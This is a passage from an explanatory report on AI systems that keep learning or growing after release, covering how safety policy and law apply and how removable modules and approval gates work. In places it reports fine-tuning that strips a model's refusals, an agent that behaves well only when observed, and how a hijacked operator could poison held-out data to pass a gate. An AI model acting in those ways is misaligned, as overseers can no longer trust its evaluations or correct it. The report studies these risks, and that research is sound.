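Test results can also prompt action outside a regular schedule. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and on internal tests from the previous few days. A similar result could prompt action on a growing system, but only if someone retested the system after it grew.

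An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, had a trigger better suited to gradual growth. It required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient methods) or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements, so small changes counted together even if none was significant alone. The interval had previously been three months, but Anthropic found that this led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods.

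## What does the law require when a system changes after approval?

A company can change its own safety policy at any time, but not the laws that specify when a modified product needs a new assessment, report or approval. Lawmakers wrote most of these laws for products that people update, so the rules depend on whether someone planned the change, how much computation it took, or whether it was "substantial". It is often unclear how they apply to a system that adds parameters or modules on its own.

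### When the EU requires a new assessment

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before releasing a high-risk system, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements including accuracy and human oversight.

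A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the European policy research centre CERRE, explains that a change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The paper adds that under EU product guidance, the provider needn't repeat tests on anything the change doesn't affect. For a growing network, the hardest part may be working out what is unaffected.

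CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys software for ranking outside applicants. The retailer later uses it to assess employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos. These changes are probably substantial. If the retailer only retrains the software on the latest twelve months of applications, it is less clear whether the change is substantial, because even routine retraining can change how well the software works for different groups.

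The Act is also unclear about whether a system that adds to its own structure needs a new assessment. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives a change of "software architecture" as an example of a change that may require one. But it exempts systems that keep learning after release by "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", if the provider determined the changes in advance and assessed them. A network that adds an adapter as it learns fits both descriptions, so its provider would probably have to rely on the exemption.

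### Could a provider describe growth in advance?

Article 43(4) of the Act makes this exemption binding. The provider must have determined the changes to the system and its performance by the time of the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will keep meeting the requirements.

A provider can specify in advance when the system may grow, what it may add and which results it must maintain, even though nobody can list the weights it will learn. The table shows two invented plans for the applicant-ranking software.

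| Part of the plan | Too vague | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Performance falls | Error above 8% on a weekly sample of 2,000 applications, three weeks in a row |
| Addition | New modules as needed | One rank-16 adapter at a time, up to five in total, with all original weights frozen |
| Training data | Data from use | Applications for the same kinds of job, with recruiters' final decisions |
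| Required results | No worse than before | Error below 10%, and a gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates at most 2 points wider than in the original version |
| Response to failure | Engineers investigate | The software removes the adapter and stops growing |

The specific plan could plausibly qualify, especially if the provider had let many copies grow under it and none had exceeded the limits. The growth rule by Mitchell and colleagues would need a cap on total additions. An agent like doubleAI's, which writes new programs and inserts them as layers, would be much harder to cover. Its provider could describe the procedure, but an assessor wouldn't know what programs the agent would write.

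CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. With a broad plan, a provider could avoid later assessments but would have to assess everything the plan allows. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

A planned change to one system can also cause problems in another. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one program estimates each patient's surgical risk, another uses the estimate to advise on anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm after surgery. The first program's provider releases an update, allowed by its plan, that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm program may then work less well, even though nobody has changed it, because its developers tested it with the old estimates. The update may not count as a substantial modification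 of any of the programs. A plan for a growing system would therefore need to limit how far the system's outputs can shift, even when the shift makes them more accurate.

### Systems that learn from their own decisions

Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from, or reduce it as far as possible. Providers must also take measures against any loops that remain.

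Suppose the applicant-ranking software wrongly gives low scores to people with career breaks. Recruiters then rarely interview them, so the software gets few examples of such people succeeding. If it adds a module to fit this data better, the module may strengthen the bias.

The provider could ask recruiters to interview a random 2% of applicants whatever their scores. But if 8% of 10,000 applicants had career breaks, recruiters would interview only about 16 applicants with breaks this way. The software could add several modules before it had enough evidence to correct the mistake.

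### Rules that don't apply yet

As of December 2026, these high-risk rules do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Suppose a company releases a recruitment system in November 2027, and the system adds a module to itself in January 2028. The company could argue that the design hasn't changed, because the rule for adding modules was part of it from the start. A regulator could answer that the network has a new part that nobody assessed. The exemption for planned changes might not help, because it depends on a first conformity assessment,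 which this system may never have had.

### Who becomes the provider of a modified model?

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. These rules have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat anything a provider does to its own model after the main training begins as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model that grows therefore doesn't legally become a new one, but the provider must keep its documentation up to date. Providers of the most advanced models must also continuously assess and reduce serious risks. These duties suit a growing model fairly well because nobody has to decide when it has become a different model.

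The rules are different when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For many language models, a provider can estimate training computation as

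C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

This threshold is far too high to catch the loss of refusals that Cao and colleagues measured. Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Cao and colleagues trained each adapter on 1,600 examples, which was enough to undo many of the model's refusals. If each example had 500 tokens, this took at most about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly one six-millionth of the threshold.

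The European Commission could still decide that a smaller modification matters, because the test is only indicative and the guidelines aren't binding. But its *General FAQ* tells developers that most fine-tuning won't make them providers.

The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines also leave unclear whether small modifications should be added together, and advises companies to track the total. If a company's weekly updates each used 1% of the original computation, the total would pass one third in the 34th week.

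When a system starts its own growth, it may be hard to say who modified it. The Commission considers control over the weights an important factor. If an assistant grows on its developer's servers, the developer is more likely to count as the modifier, even if a customer's requests triggered the growth. The customer is more likely to count as the modifier if it holds the weights and runs the assistant on its own computers.

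Adding parameters or modules can also bring a model under stricter rules. The Act presumes that a model belongs to the most advanced group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Suppose a provider trained a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and later attached an expert module that took another 2 × 10²⁴ to train. The total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks. For this reason, the guidelines call for providers to keep counting training operations throughout the model's life.

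### Change plans for medical devices

US medical device law has a more developed system for approving changes in advance. Normally, a manufacturer must make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission.

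Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, a plan describes the intended modifications and how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release the software. It also includes an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the modifications separately and together.

Suppose a program detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. A plan could allow the manufacturer to retrain it for new scanners, as long as the program still found at least 90% of collapsed lungs in a reserved set of images. The plan couldn't allow the program to start diagnosing cancer, because changes must normally stay within the device's intended use. The simulations of approval policies suggest that the manufacturer should also compare each version with the original, so that small losses don't accumulate.

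The FDA expects planned modifications to be specific enough to test. A plan to add one adapter for each new scanner, and to test it before release, might meet this standard, but permission to add any structure that improves results almost certainly wouldn't. The guidance allows for automatic updates and for versions that differ between hospitals, so it doesn't rule out growth that a system starts itself. But a network that added neurons between tests would be hard to keep within any such plan.

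In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA described the AI software it had authorised so far as typically "locked", meaning that the same input always gives the same result. Manufacturers can use a change plan to release a series of locked versions, so having a plan isn't evidence that a device learns continuously. Some authorised devices do adapt to their users. The iLet insulin pump, which the FDA cleared in 2023, starts from a patient's weight and keeps adjusting its doses to that patient's needs. It does this by adjusting quantities in a dosing algorithm, which is very different from adding parts to a neural network.

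### State laws and a model that changes daily

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the developer's later fine-tuning and other material modifications, so a model that grows after release could come under the law. Learning under a customer's control may not count.

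Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide which modifications need a report. They can therefore largely set the threshold themselves, much as they do in their voluntary policies.

When a model changes daily, which earlier version it is compared with matters as much as the threshold for reporting a change. Suppose a developer publishes a report whenever the model's score on dangerous tasks rises by 5 points, and the score rises by 0.2 points a day. The developer will never publish a report if it compares each version with the previous day's, but it will publish one every 25 days if it compares each version with the last one it reported on.

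New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. SB 53 generally gives them 15 days. A model that changes every five hours would go through about 14 versions before the RAISE Act deadline and 72 before the SB 53 deadline, so the developer would need saved copies of earlier versions to investigate the incident.

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large developers. If a model changes daily, an auditor who tested only the current version would see one of the year's 365 versions. The audit would be more useful if it covered the developer's approval gate, its update logs and a sample of saved versions.

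### Aircraft and machines

The AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply directly to aircraft, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covered models that engineers train before approval and then freeze. It excluded models that keep learning in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguished "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Neither document gave manufacturers a way to certify a network like NASA's, which could add nodes during flight.

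The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, addresses changing systems more directly by requiring an outside assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A vision system that learns to sort new parts wouldn't normally be a safety component, but one that stops a robot when a person comes near would be. By August 2028, the Commission must also add requirements for AI in machinery that correspond to the AI Act's high-risk rules.

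### Who is liable for what a system learns?

Wilf-Townsend argues that learning in use weakens both main approaches to regulating AI. Laws that target models often select them by the computation used in training, which is a less reliable guide to their abilities if they gain more later. Counting later training, as California and the EU do, only partly solves this, since a small amount of training can have a large effect. Laws that target companies focus on how developers behave, but important changes may happen after a model leaves the developer's control.

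In his insurance example, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model, and a software company then retrains the model for insurance work. After an insurance agent has used the product for some time, it learns to discriminate illegally against clients, though no one intended this.

The agent's use caused the change, but the agent may have had no way to notice or prevent it. The software company might be the one to hold liable, because it chose to adapt a general model to a business with its own legal risks. The developer probably knows most about how the model works, but it no longer controls what the model learns. The companies that know most about advanced models now usually control them too, which makes them a natural target for regulation, but that could change if models learn in use.

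Separate modules might make the cause easier to establish. If the agent's copy stored everything it learned in one adapter, investigators could switch the adapter off and see whether the discrimination stopped. A court would still have to decide whether the agent should have noticed the discrimination, the software company should have tested for it, or the developer should have prevented it.

Liability is simpler when a user deliberately changes a model to do something illegal. Wilf-Townsend sees a strong argument for holding that user responsible, but such users may be hard to detect or unable to pay for the harm. He expects regulators may want continuous monitoring, inspections of individual copies, or limits on how developers allow their models to change.

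Continuous monitoring of individual copies could seriously reduce privacy. The insurance agent's copy might have learned from clients' medical and financial records. To limit this intrusion, the software company could run invented applications through each copy and report only the scores, without reading any real conversations. These tests would miss discrimination that the invented applications didn't trigger, and investigators might still need the private records to find out how any discrimination began. If the copy ran on the agent's own computer, the company would need access to that computer even to run the tests.

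The other responses also have drawbacks. Limits on learning could prevent useful changes as well as harmful ones. If users were liable for everything their copies learned, a small insurance agency might not use the technology.

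## Should growth be forbidden, confined to removable parts, or allowed under rules?

The design of a growing system partly determines how hard it is to test, audit and regulate. A developer can keep the network fixed and let the system learn by writing notes, allow new parameters only in removable modules, or let every part of the network change but control which versions reach users.

### Learning through readable text

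A 2026 series of essays, *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, generally favours systems that learn by writing text. The third essay, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, distinguishes bounded updates, which can move a system only a limited distance from the version evaluators tested, from unbounded ones, which can move it arbitrarily far. It also distinguishes legible updates, where people can read what the system has learned, from opaque ones, where they can't. Both distinctions are matters of degree. The essay considers the risks much greater when updates are both unbounded and opaque, as changes to weights tend to be.

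Suppose an assistant at an accounting firm learns that clients complain when it points out small errors. If it writes "don't mention errors under $50" in its notes, a manager can find the line, see when it appeared and delete it. If the same lesson goes into the weights, it is hard even to tell how much of the assistant's behavior it affects, as *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues.

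Notes could also help people notice changes in an agent's goals. An agent that starts with separate rules against lying, stealing and breaking promises might come to treat them all as ways to prevent suffering, and then lie whenever it expects lying to prevent suffering. The essay calls this process value systematization, Richard Ngo's term. An agent with a lasting memory could keep such a conclusion, and copies that share the memory could pick it up. If agents had to store their conclusions as text, a monitor could look for them. The essay predicts that agents will reflect on their goals, but acknowledges that several other researchers disagree.

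Keeping the weights fixed doesn't guarantee that people can read what a system has learned, however. Some systems save a network's internal activity and reload it later. The weights stay the same, but the saved states are hard to inspect or edit. A developer that wants readable learning would have to rule out these saved states too.

AI systems can already store some useful learning as text. On Continual Learning Bench, the best system achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement by keeping its whole history in its input. But readable lessons can still be harmful, as the SEABench tests showed, and checking them takes time. An agent that writes 300 notes a day will have about 110,000 after a year, and a person who spends 20 seconds on each would need about 600 hours to check them, so in practice other AI models would do most of the reading.

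A store of notes also becomes less reliable as it grows. Suppose an agent looks up the five most relevant notes before each task, and an important warning ranks fourth. As similar notes accumulate, the warning falls to ninth, and the agent acts as if it had never learned it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this functional forgetting. Summaries can also overwrite the details they came from.

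Steven Byrnes, a neuroscientist and AI safety researcher quoted in the essay, raises a more basic objection. He is interested in open-ended learning, in which an AI invents a new field, then others that build on it, without human help. He believes language models can't do this, and that if they can, they will need to keep updating their weights, because otherwise their input would have to hold centuries of knowledge they never saw in training. This may matter for some research, but according to the essay, readable methods will plausibly be enough to automate most white-collar jobs.

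Even so, companies might not accept the restriction. The essay predicts that once continual learning is widespread, somebody will release open-source agents with unbounded updates. If those agents are much more capable, commercial developers will face pressure to match them. Developers might instead keep such agents for internal use and a few trusted partners, and regularly release tested snapshots to everyone else. This would protect the public from untested changes, but the developers' own staff would work with the least predictable version.

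Text is also easy to copy. If everything an agent has learned is in a few files, it can start another copy of itself with those files, without stealing any weights. The essay acknowledges that text may be more dangerous than weights in this respect, but it treats opaque memories shared by many copies as the greater concern. Small modules have a similar weakness. An adapter with 4.2 million parameters takes up only about 8 megabytes, although it works only with a matching base model.

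### Growing only in removable parts

Modules can hold skills that are hard to put into words, while the core stays the same as when evaluators tested it. The operator can also remove a harmful module, but the core or another module may have the same ability.

Researchers have therefore tried to control where a network stores what it learns. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply each weight's usual training update by a mask m that depends on the example:

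change in weight = −(step size) × m × (gradient).

For a text about viruses, m might be 1 in one module and 0 everywhere else. The whole network still processes the text, but only that module learns from it.

In one experiment, researchers trained a language model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 terms related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first raised the model's average error more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on hazardous biology (by 1.69). The researchers repaired the model with a little ordinary training, then tried to restore its biology knowledge by training it on two biology examples. Its error was still 0.18 above the original level on biology, but only 0.03 above it on web text. The remaining loss was selective but modest, with the model typically giving the correct next token about 17%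 less probability than before on biology and 3% less on web text.

The effect on biology was almost as large when the researchers left the 20 routed terms out of the measurement. They attribute this to absorption: once a module has a feature that helps with related text, training does less to build the same feature elsewhere in the network. This would be useful in a deployed system, where nobody can label every relevant conversation.

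In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built a language model with 800 million parameters and a separate module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Operators can switch each module on or off. With a module off, the model performed much like one that had never seen that subject's data. When trained on 512 passages, it also relearned the subject less easily than models treated with "unlearning", which adjusts a finished model's weights to suppress knowledge. The researchers expect that someone with much more data could recover part of the ability, as is also true of models that never saw the data.

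The researchers measure what remains after removal by finding the point in an ordinary model's training when it performed equally well. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, the model with one topic's module removed did as well on that topic as an ordinary model 61% of the way through training. A model that had never seen the topic did as well as an ordinary model 65% of the way through. So even perfect removal leaves whatever the network can work out from its other knowledge. For example, a model that can write children's stories can probably write one about a deadline without having seen that topic.

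In the experiment with four subjects, about half of the specialised training batches were also designed to update both the core and the module. This makes the model better at the subject but leaves more of the ability in the core when the module is off. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) measured leakage in a related method and found very little in an artificial test with two languages, although the method required extra computation.

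All these networks had their modules from the start of training. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead add removable experts to an already trained mixture of experts and move hazardous knowledge into them. They compare how often the router chooses each expert for hazardous and general text. An expert chosen for 12% of hazardous tokens and 4% of general ones has a difference of 8 percentage points, while one chosen for 30% of both has a difference of zero. They copy the experts with the largest differences, then train only the copies on hazardous text and only the original experts on general text. While the network processes general text, they set the copies' routing scores to minus infinity so that the router can't choose them.

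Deleting the copies from Qwen3.5, an open model with 35 billion parameters, lowered its score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology by 48.4 percentage points and changed its score on a general knowledge test by less than 3. After another 250 million tokens of ordinary training, its hazardous biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, where guessing would give about 25%. With the best of the unlearning methods tested for comparison, it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

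However, Jin and colleagues attach the removable experts during this later training and detach them afterwards, so the experts can absorb hazardous knowledge that would otherwise return to the rest of the network. Someone who downloads the public version and trains it doesn't have those experts. The result is therefore better evidence about a developer updating its own product than about someone retraining a downloaded copy. Some hazardous knowledge also stayed in the original experts and in parts that the relocation never trained, such as the attention layers. The researchers used a light round of unlearning to reduce it.

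FlexOlmo shows that a module's name is a poor guide to the effect of removing it. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news and stayed about as good at unrelated tasks. But the public model, which has no news expert, already scored 76.0 for news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full system. Programming ability was even less confined to one module. Further training on only the mathematics collection raised the public model's programming score from 1.1 to 15.8, while training instead on only the code collection raised it to 21.0. An operator who removed the code expert to stop the system from programming might find that the mathematics expert could provide much of the same ability.

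Removal is more dependable for the training data themselves. In FlexOlmo, only one expert learns from each private collection, so removing that expert removes the collection's influence. Shi and colleagues tried to make the model reproduce 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection. They succeeded with 0.7% of them when the mathematics expert was present, and with 0.1% when they used the public model, which was not trained on the collection.

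Cloud and colleagues also tried to isolate unwanted behaviour. They trained a simulated agent to go to diamonds and avoid ghosts, but could see which one it reached in only some episodes. With ordinary training, the agent learned to avoid ghosts when observed and to seek nearby ones when not. With gradient routing, the two behaviours developed in separate experts, so the researchers could use the diamond expert alone. With 5% of the squares observed, this method performed about as well as other methods did with six times as much observation.

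*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning in language models with up to 8 billion parameters. It puts the new learning into adapters on a frozen model, and its monitors consistently miss some kinds of bad behaviour. This is the closest of these experiments to a product that grows during use, because such a product would also start from a finished model and have imperfect monitors.

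Some abilities may be impossible to separate from others. Cloud and colleagues point out that much of the knowledge needed to make biological weapons is ordinary biology, so removing the weapons knowledge may damage the ordinary biology too. Removing a module also can't undo harm it has already caused, or recall copies that other people have made.

### Letting everything change, with a gate

Frozen parts can stop a system from adapting. Suppose a program predicts electricity demand from the weather, and then many households buy electric cars. If the program has no input for the number of cars, retraining its weights can't fully fix its predictions. In *SoftModel* (August 2026), independent researcher Zhoumin Xie argues that a fixed structure is therefore a hidden form of freezing. In one of Xie's experiments, a network that gained a missing input reduced its error to 0.0014, while the same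 network without it couldn't get below about 5.7.

No part of Xie's system is permanently frozen. The system can widen a layer, place a small network inside a neuron, add layers, accept new inputs or grow attention heads. Each of these insertions leaves the network's outputs unchanged at the moment it is made. The system can also train a replacement for the whole model from stored data.

The system keeps two copies of the model. Users get answers from the serving copy, while the working copy trains and grows freely. Before a release, the system scores both copies on the most recent held-out examples, which it never uses for training. The working copy replaces the serving copy only if it scores strictly higher. If the serving copy gets 41 of 50 answers right, the working copy needs at least 42.

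The held-out examples have to be recent for the system to adapt. Suppose the correct answers changed in June, and the held-out data contain 100 examples from before the change and 100 from after it. If the old version gets only the first 100 right and the new version gets only the last 100 right, they tie, and the gate blocks the new version. On the last 100 alone, the new version scores 100 and the old one scores 0, so the gate lets the new version through. But testing only on recent examples also lets the system lose any ability those examples don't test.

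Adding a class to a classifier can't leave its output exactly unchanged. Suppose a classifier scores two classes 2 and 1, which the softmax function turns into probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. A third class would leave these unchanged only if its score were minus infinity. Jin and colleagues could use that score because they didn't want their removable experts to process or learn from general text. But a new class has to learn, and with that score its error on its first example would be infinite, so training couldn't begin.

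Xie therefore gives the new class a score of −10 for every input. In this example, its probability is

e⁻¹⁰ / (e² + e¹ + e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.0000045.

The old probabilities hardly change, and the error on the new class's first example is about 12.3, which is large but finite. *SoftModel* puts the change in the old probabilities at less than 0.001, but that figure depends on the old classes' scores. If both old classes scored −5, the new class would get a probability of 0.0034 and each old one would fall from 0.5 to about 0.498.

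### What SoftModel's tests found

Xie tested the system on standard collections of small images. In one test, the network learned handwritten digits two at a time. In another, it learned 40 versions of a digit task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. The table gives averages over ten runs, except for the range in the second row.

| Measurement | Growing network | Comparison network |
|---|---|---|
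| Final accuracy on digits learned in pairs | 58.0% | 75.4% (started at the largest size the growing network could reach) |
| Loss of ability to learn new shuffled tasks, in percentage points | −2.6 to 5.0 | 4.9 to 10.8 (small and fixed) |
| Accuracy across all 40 tasks, before review | 18.2% | 17.2% (small and fixed) |
| Accuracy across all 40 tasks, with a short review before each test | 21.5% | 15.8% (small and fixed) |

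The second row compares accuracy on new tasks early and late in the sequence, after one pass through each task's data. In all ten runs, the growing network kept more of its ability to learn than the small fixed one did. But it remembered little, given that guessing would score about 10% on the 40 tasks. Xie didn't run the 40-task test on a network that was large from the start, so it isn't clear that growth was necessary.

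Growth alone didn't prevent forgetting either. When the data switched completely from one subject to another, the error on the old subject rose by a factor of 552 to 1,362. Reviewing stored examples three times at spaced intervals limited the increase to a factor of 73 to 149.

Xie wrote down the criteria for success before running the experiments and reported the failures. Of 64 claims, the evidence supported 35, another 20 held only within stated limits, four were unresolved failures, and the other five were demonstrations or background. Networks didn't grow more on harder tasks when they already had enough capacity. Letting a model learn from its own stored data didn't close the gap Xie had measured, and lessons chosen to address the model's uncertainty made it worse in two of three runs.

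The gate went through several designs. The first adopted eight additions on unchanging data, and all eight were mistakes. A stricter version made only two mistakes there, but it also blocked useful growth. On changing data, the growing network was compared with a fixed network that kept training, and it met the target in only one of five runs, down from three. A later design kept the old network in service while a larger candidate trained beside it. This prevented lasting mistakes in four of five runs, but the growing network still met the target in only one, because testing a candidate takes time and the fixed network keeps its early lead during that period.

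One fault let a broken model into service. The program had saved a good version in case it needed to reverse a release, but it overwrote that version with a model whose training had gone badly wrong before deciding whether to reverse. That model's error was 11.38. After Xie made the saved version impossible to overwrite, the error was 0.65. The rules for controlling growth are software too, so developers have to test them as carefully as the network.

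### How far SoftModel's rules could extend

The networks in these experiments had at most tens of thousands of parameters, and one researcher designed and ran the whole programme. At this size, the system can retrain a candidate on all its stored data and save every version. *SoftModel* acknowledges that this would be a luxury for models that take up gigabytes.

The safeguards also assume that the operator may be careless but is honest. The operator that trains the model also supplies the held-out examples, so it could put the same false answers in both the training data and the held-out examples and get a worse model through the gate. An AI operator hijacked by a malicious message could do the same. Xie recommends that a separate party supply the held-out data when the operator may not be honest. An operator can also restore an older version without passing the gate.

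The gate also sets no minimum improvement, so a useless change that affects 20 answers, each equally likely to become right or wrong, has a 41% chance of passing. Xie leaves operators to set a margin and limit reuse of the same examples.

Most importantly, the gate measures performance but not harm. A model that predicts which patients will miss appointments might become more accurate by using their addresses as a stand-in for race, and the change would still pass the gate. The working copy is a good place to test for such harms because no user depends on it.

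Xie's design is also less permissive for language models than it first appears, because it doesn't change the language model's weights. The language model operates the system through software tools and supplies general knowledge, while the small growing network learns judgements about one subject. The arrangement therefore resembles a fixed core with a separate learning part that an operator could disconnect.

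### What evidence would decide

The case for allowing only notes depends on how much useful learning fits into text, and results so far are mixed. The model in the Doc-to-LoRA experiment did better with a short passage in its input than with an adapter made from that passage, but in the SIA-W experiment, weight updates improved on what better prompts and tools had achieved. A better test would give identical agents several months of work in a field missing from their training. Some would learn only through notes, some through adapters, and some by changing the whole network. If the agents with notes did nearly as well as the others, there would be little reason to accept opaque weight changes in ordinary products. If they fell behind only in advanced research, developers could limit weight changes to that work.

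The main uncertainty about removable modules is whether abilities stay inside them when a system learns from unlabelled conversations. Researchers could test this by letting copies of a system learn in use for months, removing a module, and then training both the copies and the original checkpoint on the same few hundred examples of a dangerous task. The removal would have worked if the copies learned the task no faster than the original, but if they learned it much faster, some of the ability would have spread to parts that the operator kept. A completely frozen core would pass this test once every module was removed, so the test matters most for systems that keep other modules or continue to train the core.

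If a system may grow freely as long as its changes pass a gate, researchers need to know whether the gate can detect harmful changes that also improve performance. Xie offered the system untrained clones, which had nothing to contribute, and it correctly refused them all. A harder test would secretly include updates that make a model more useful but also weaken its refusals or teach it something dangerous. The share of these updates that reached the serving copy would directly measure the gate's safety. So far, Xie's tests have measured only the gate's effect on performance.
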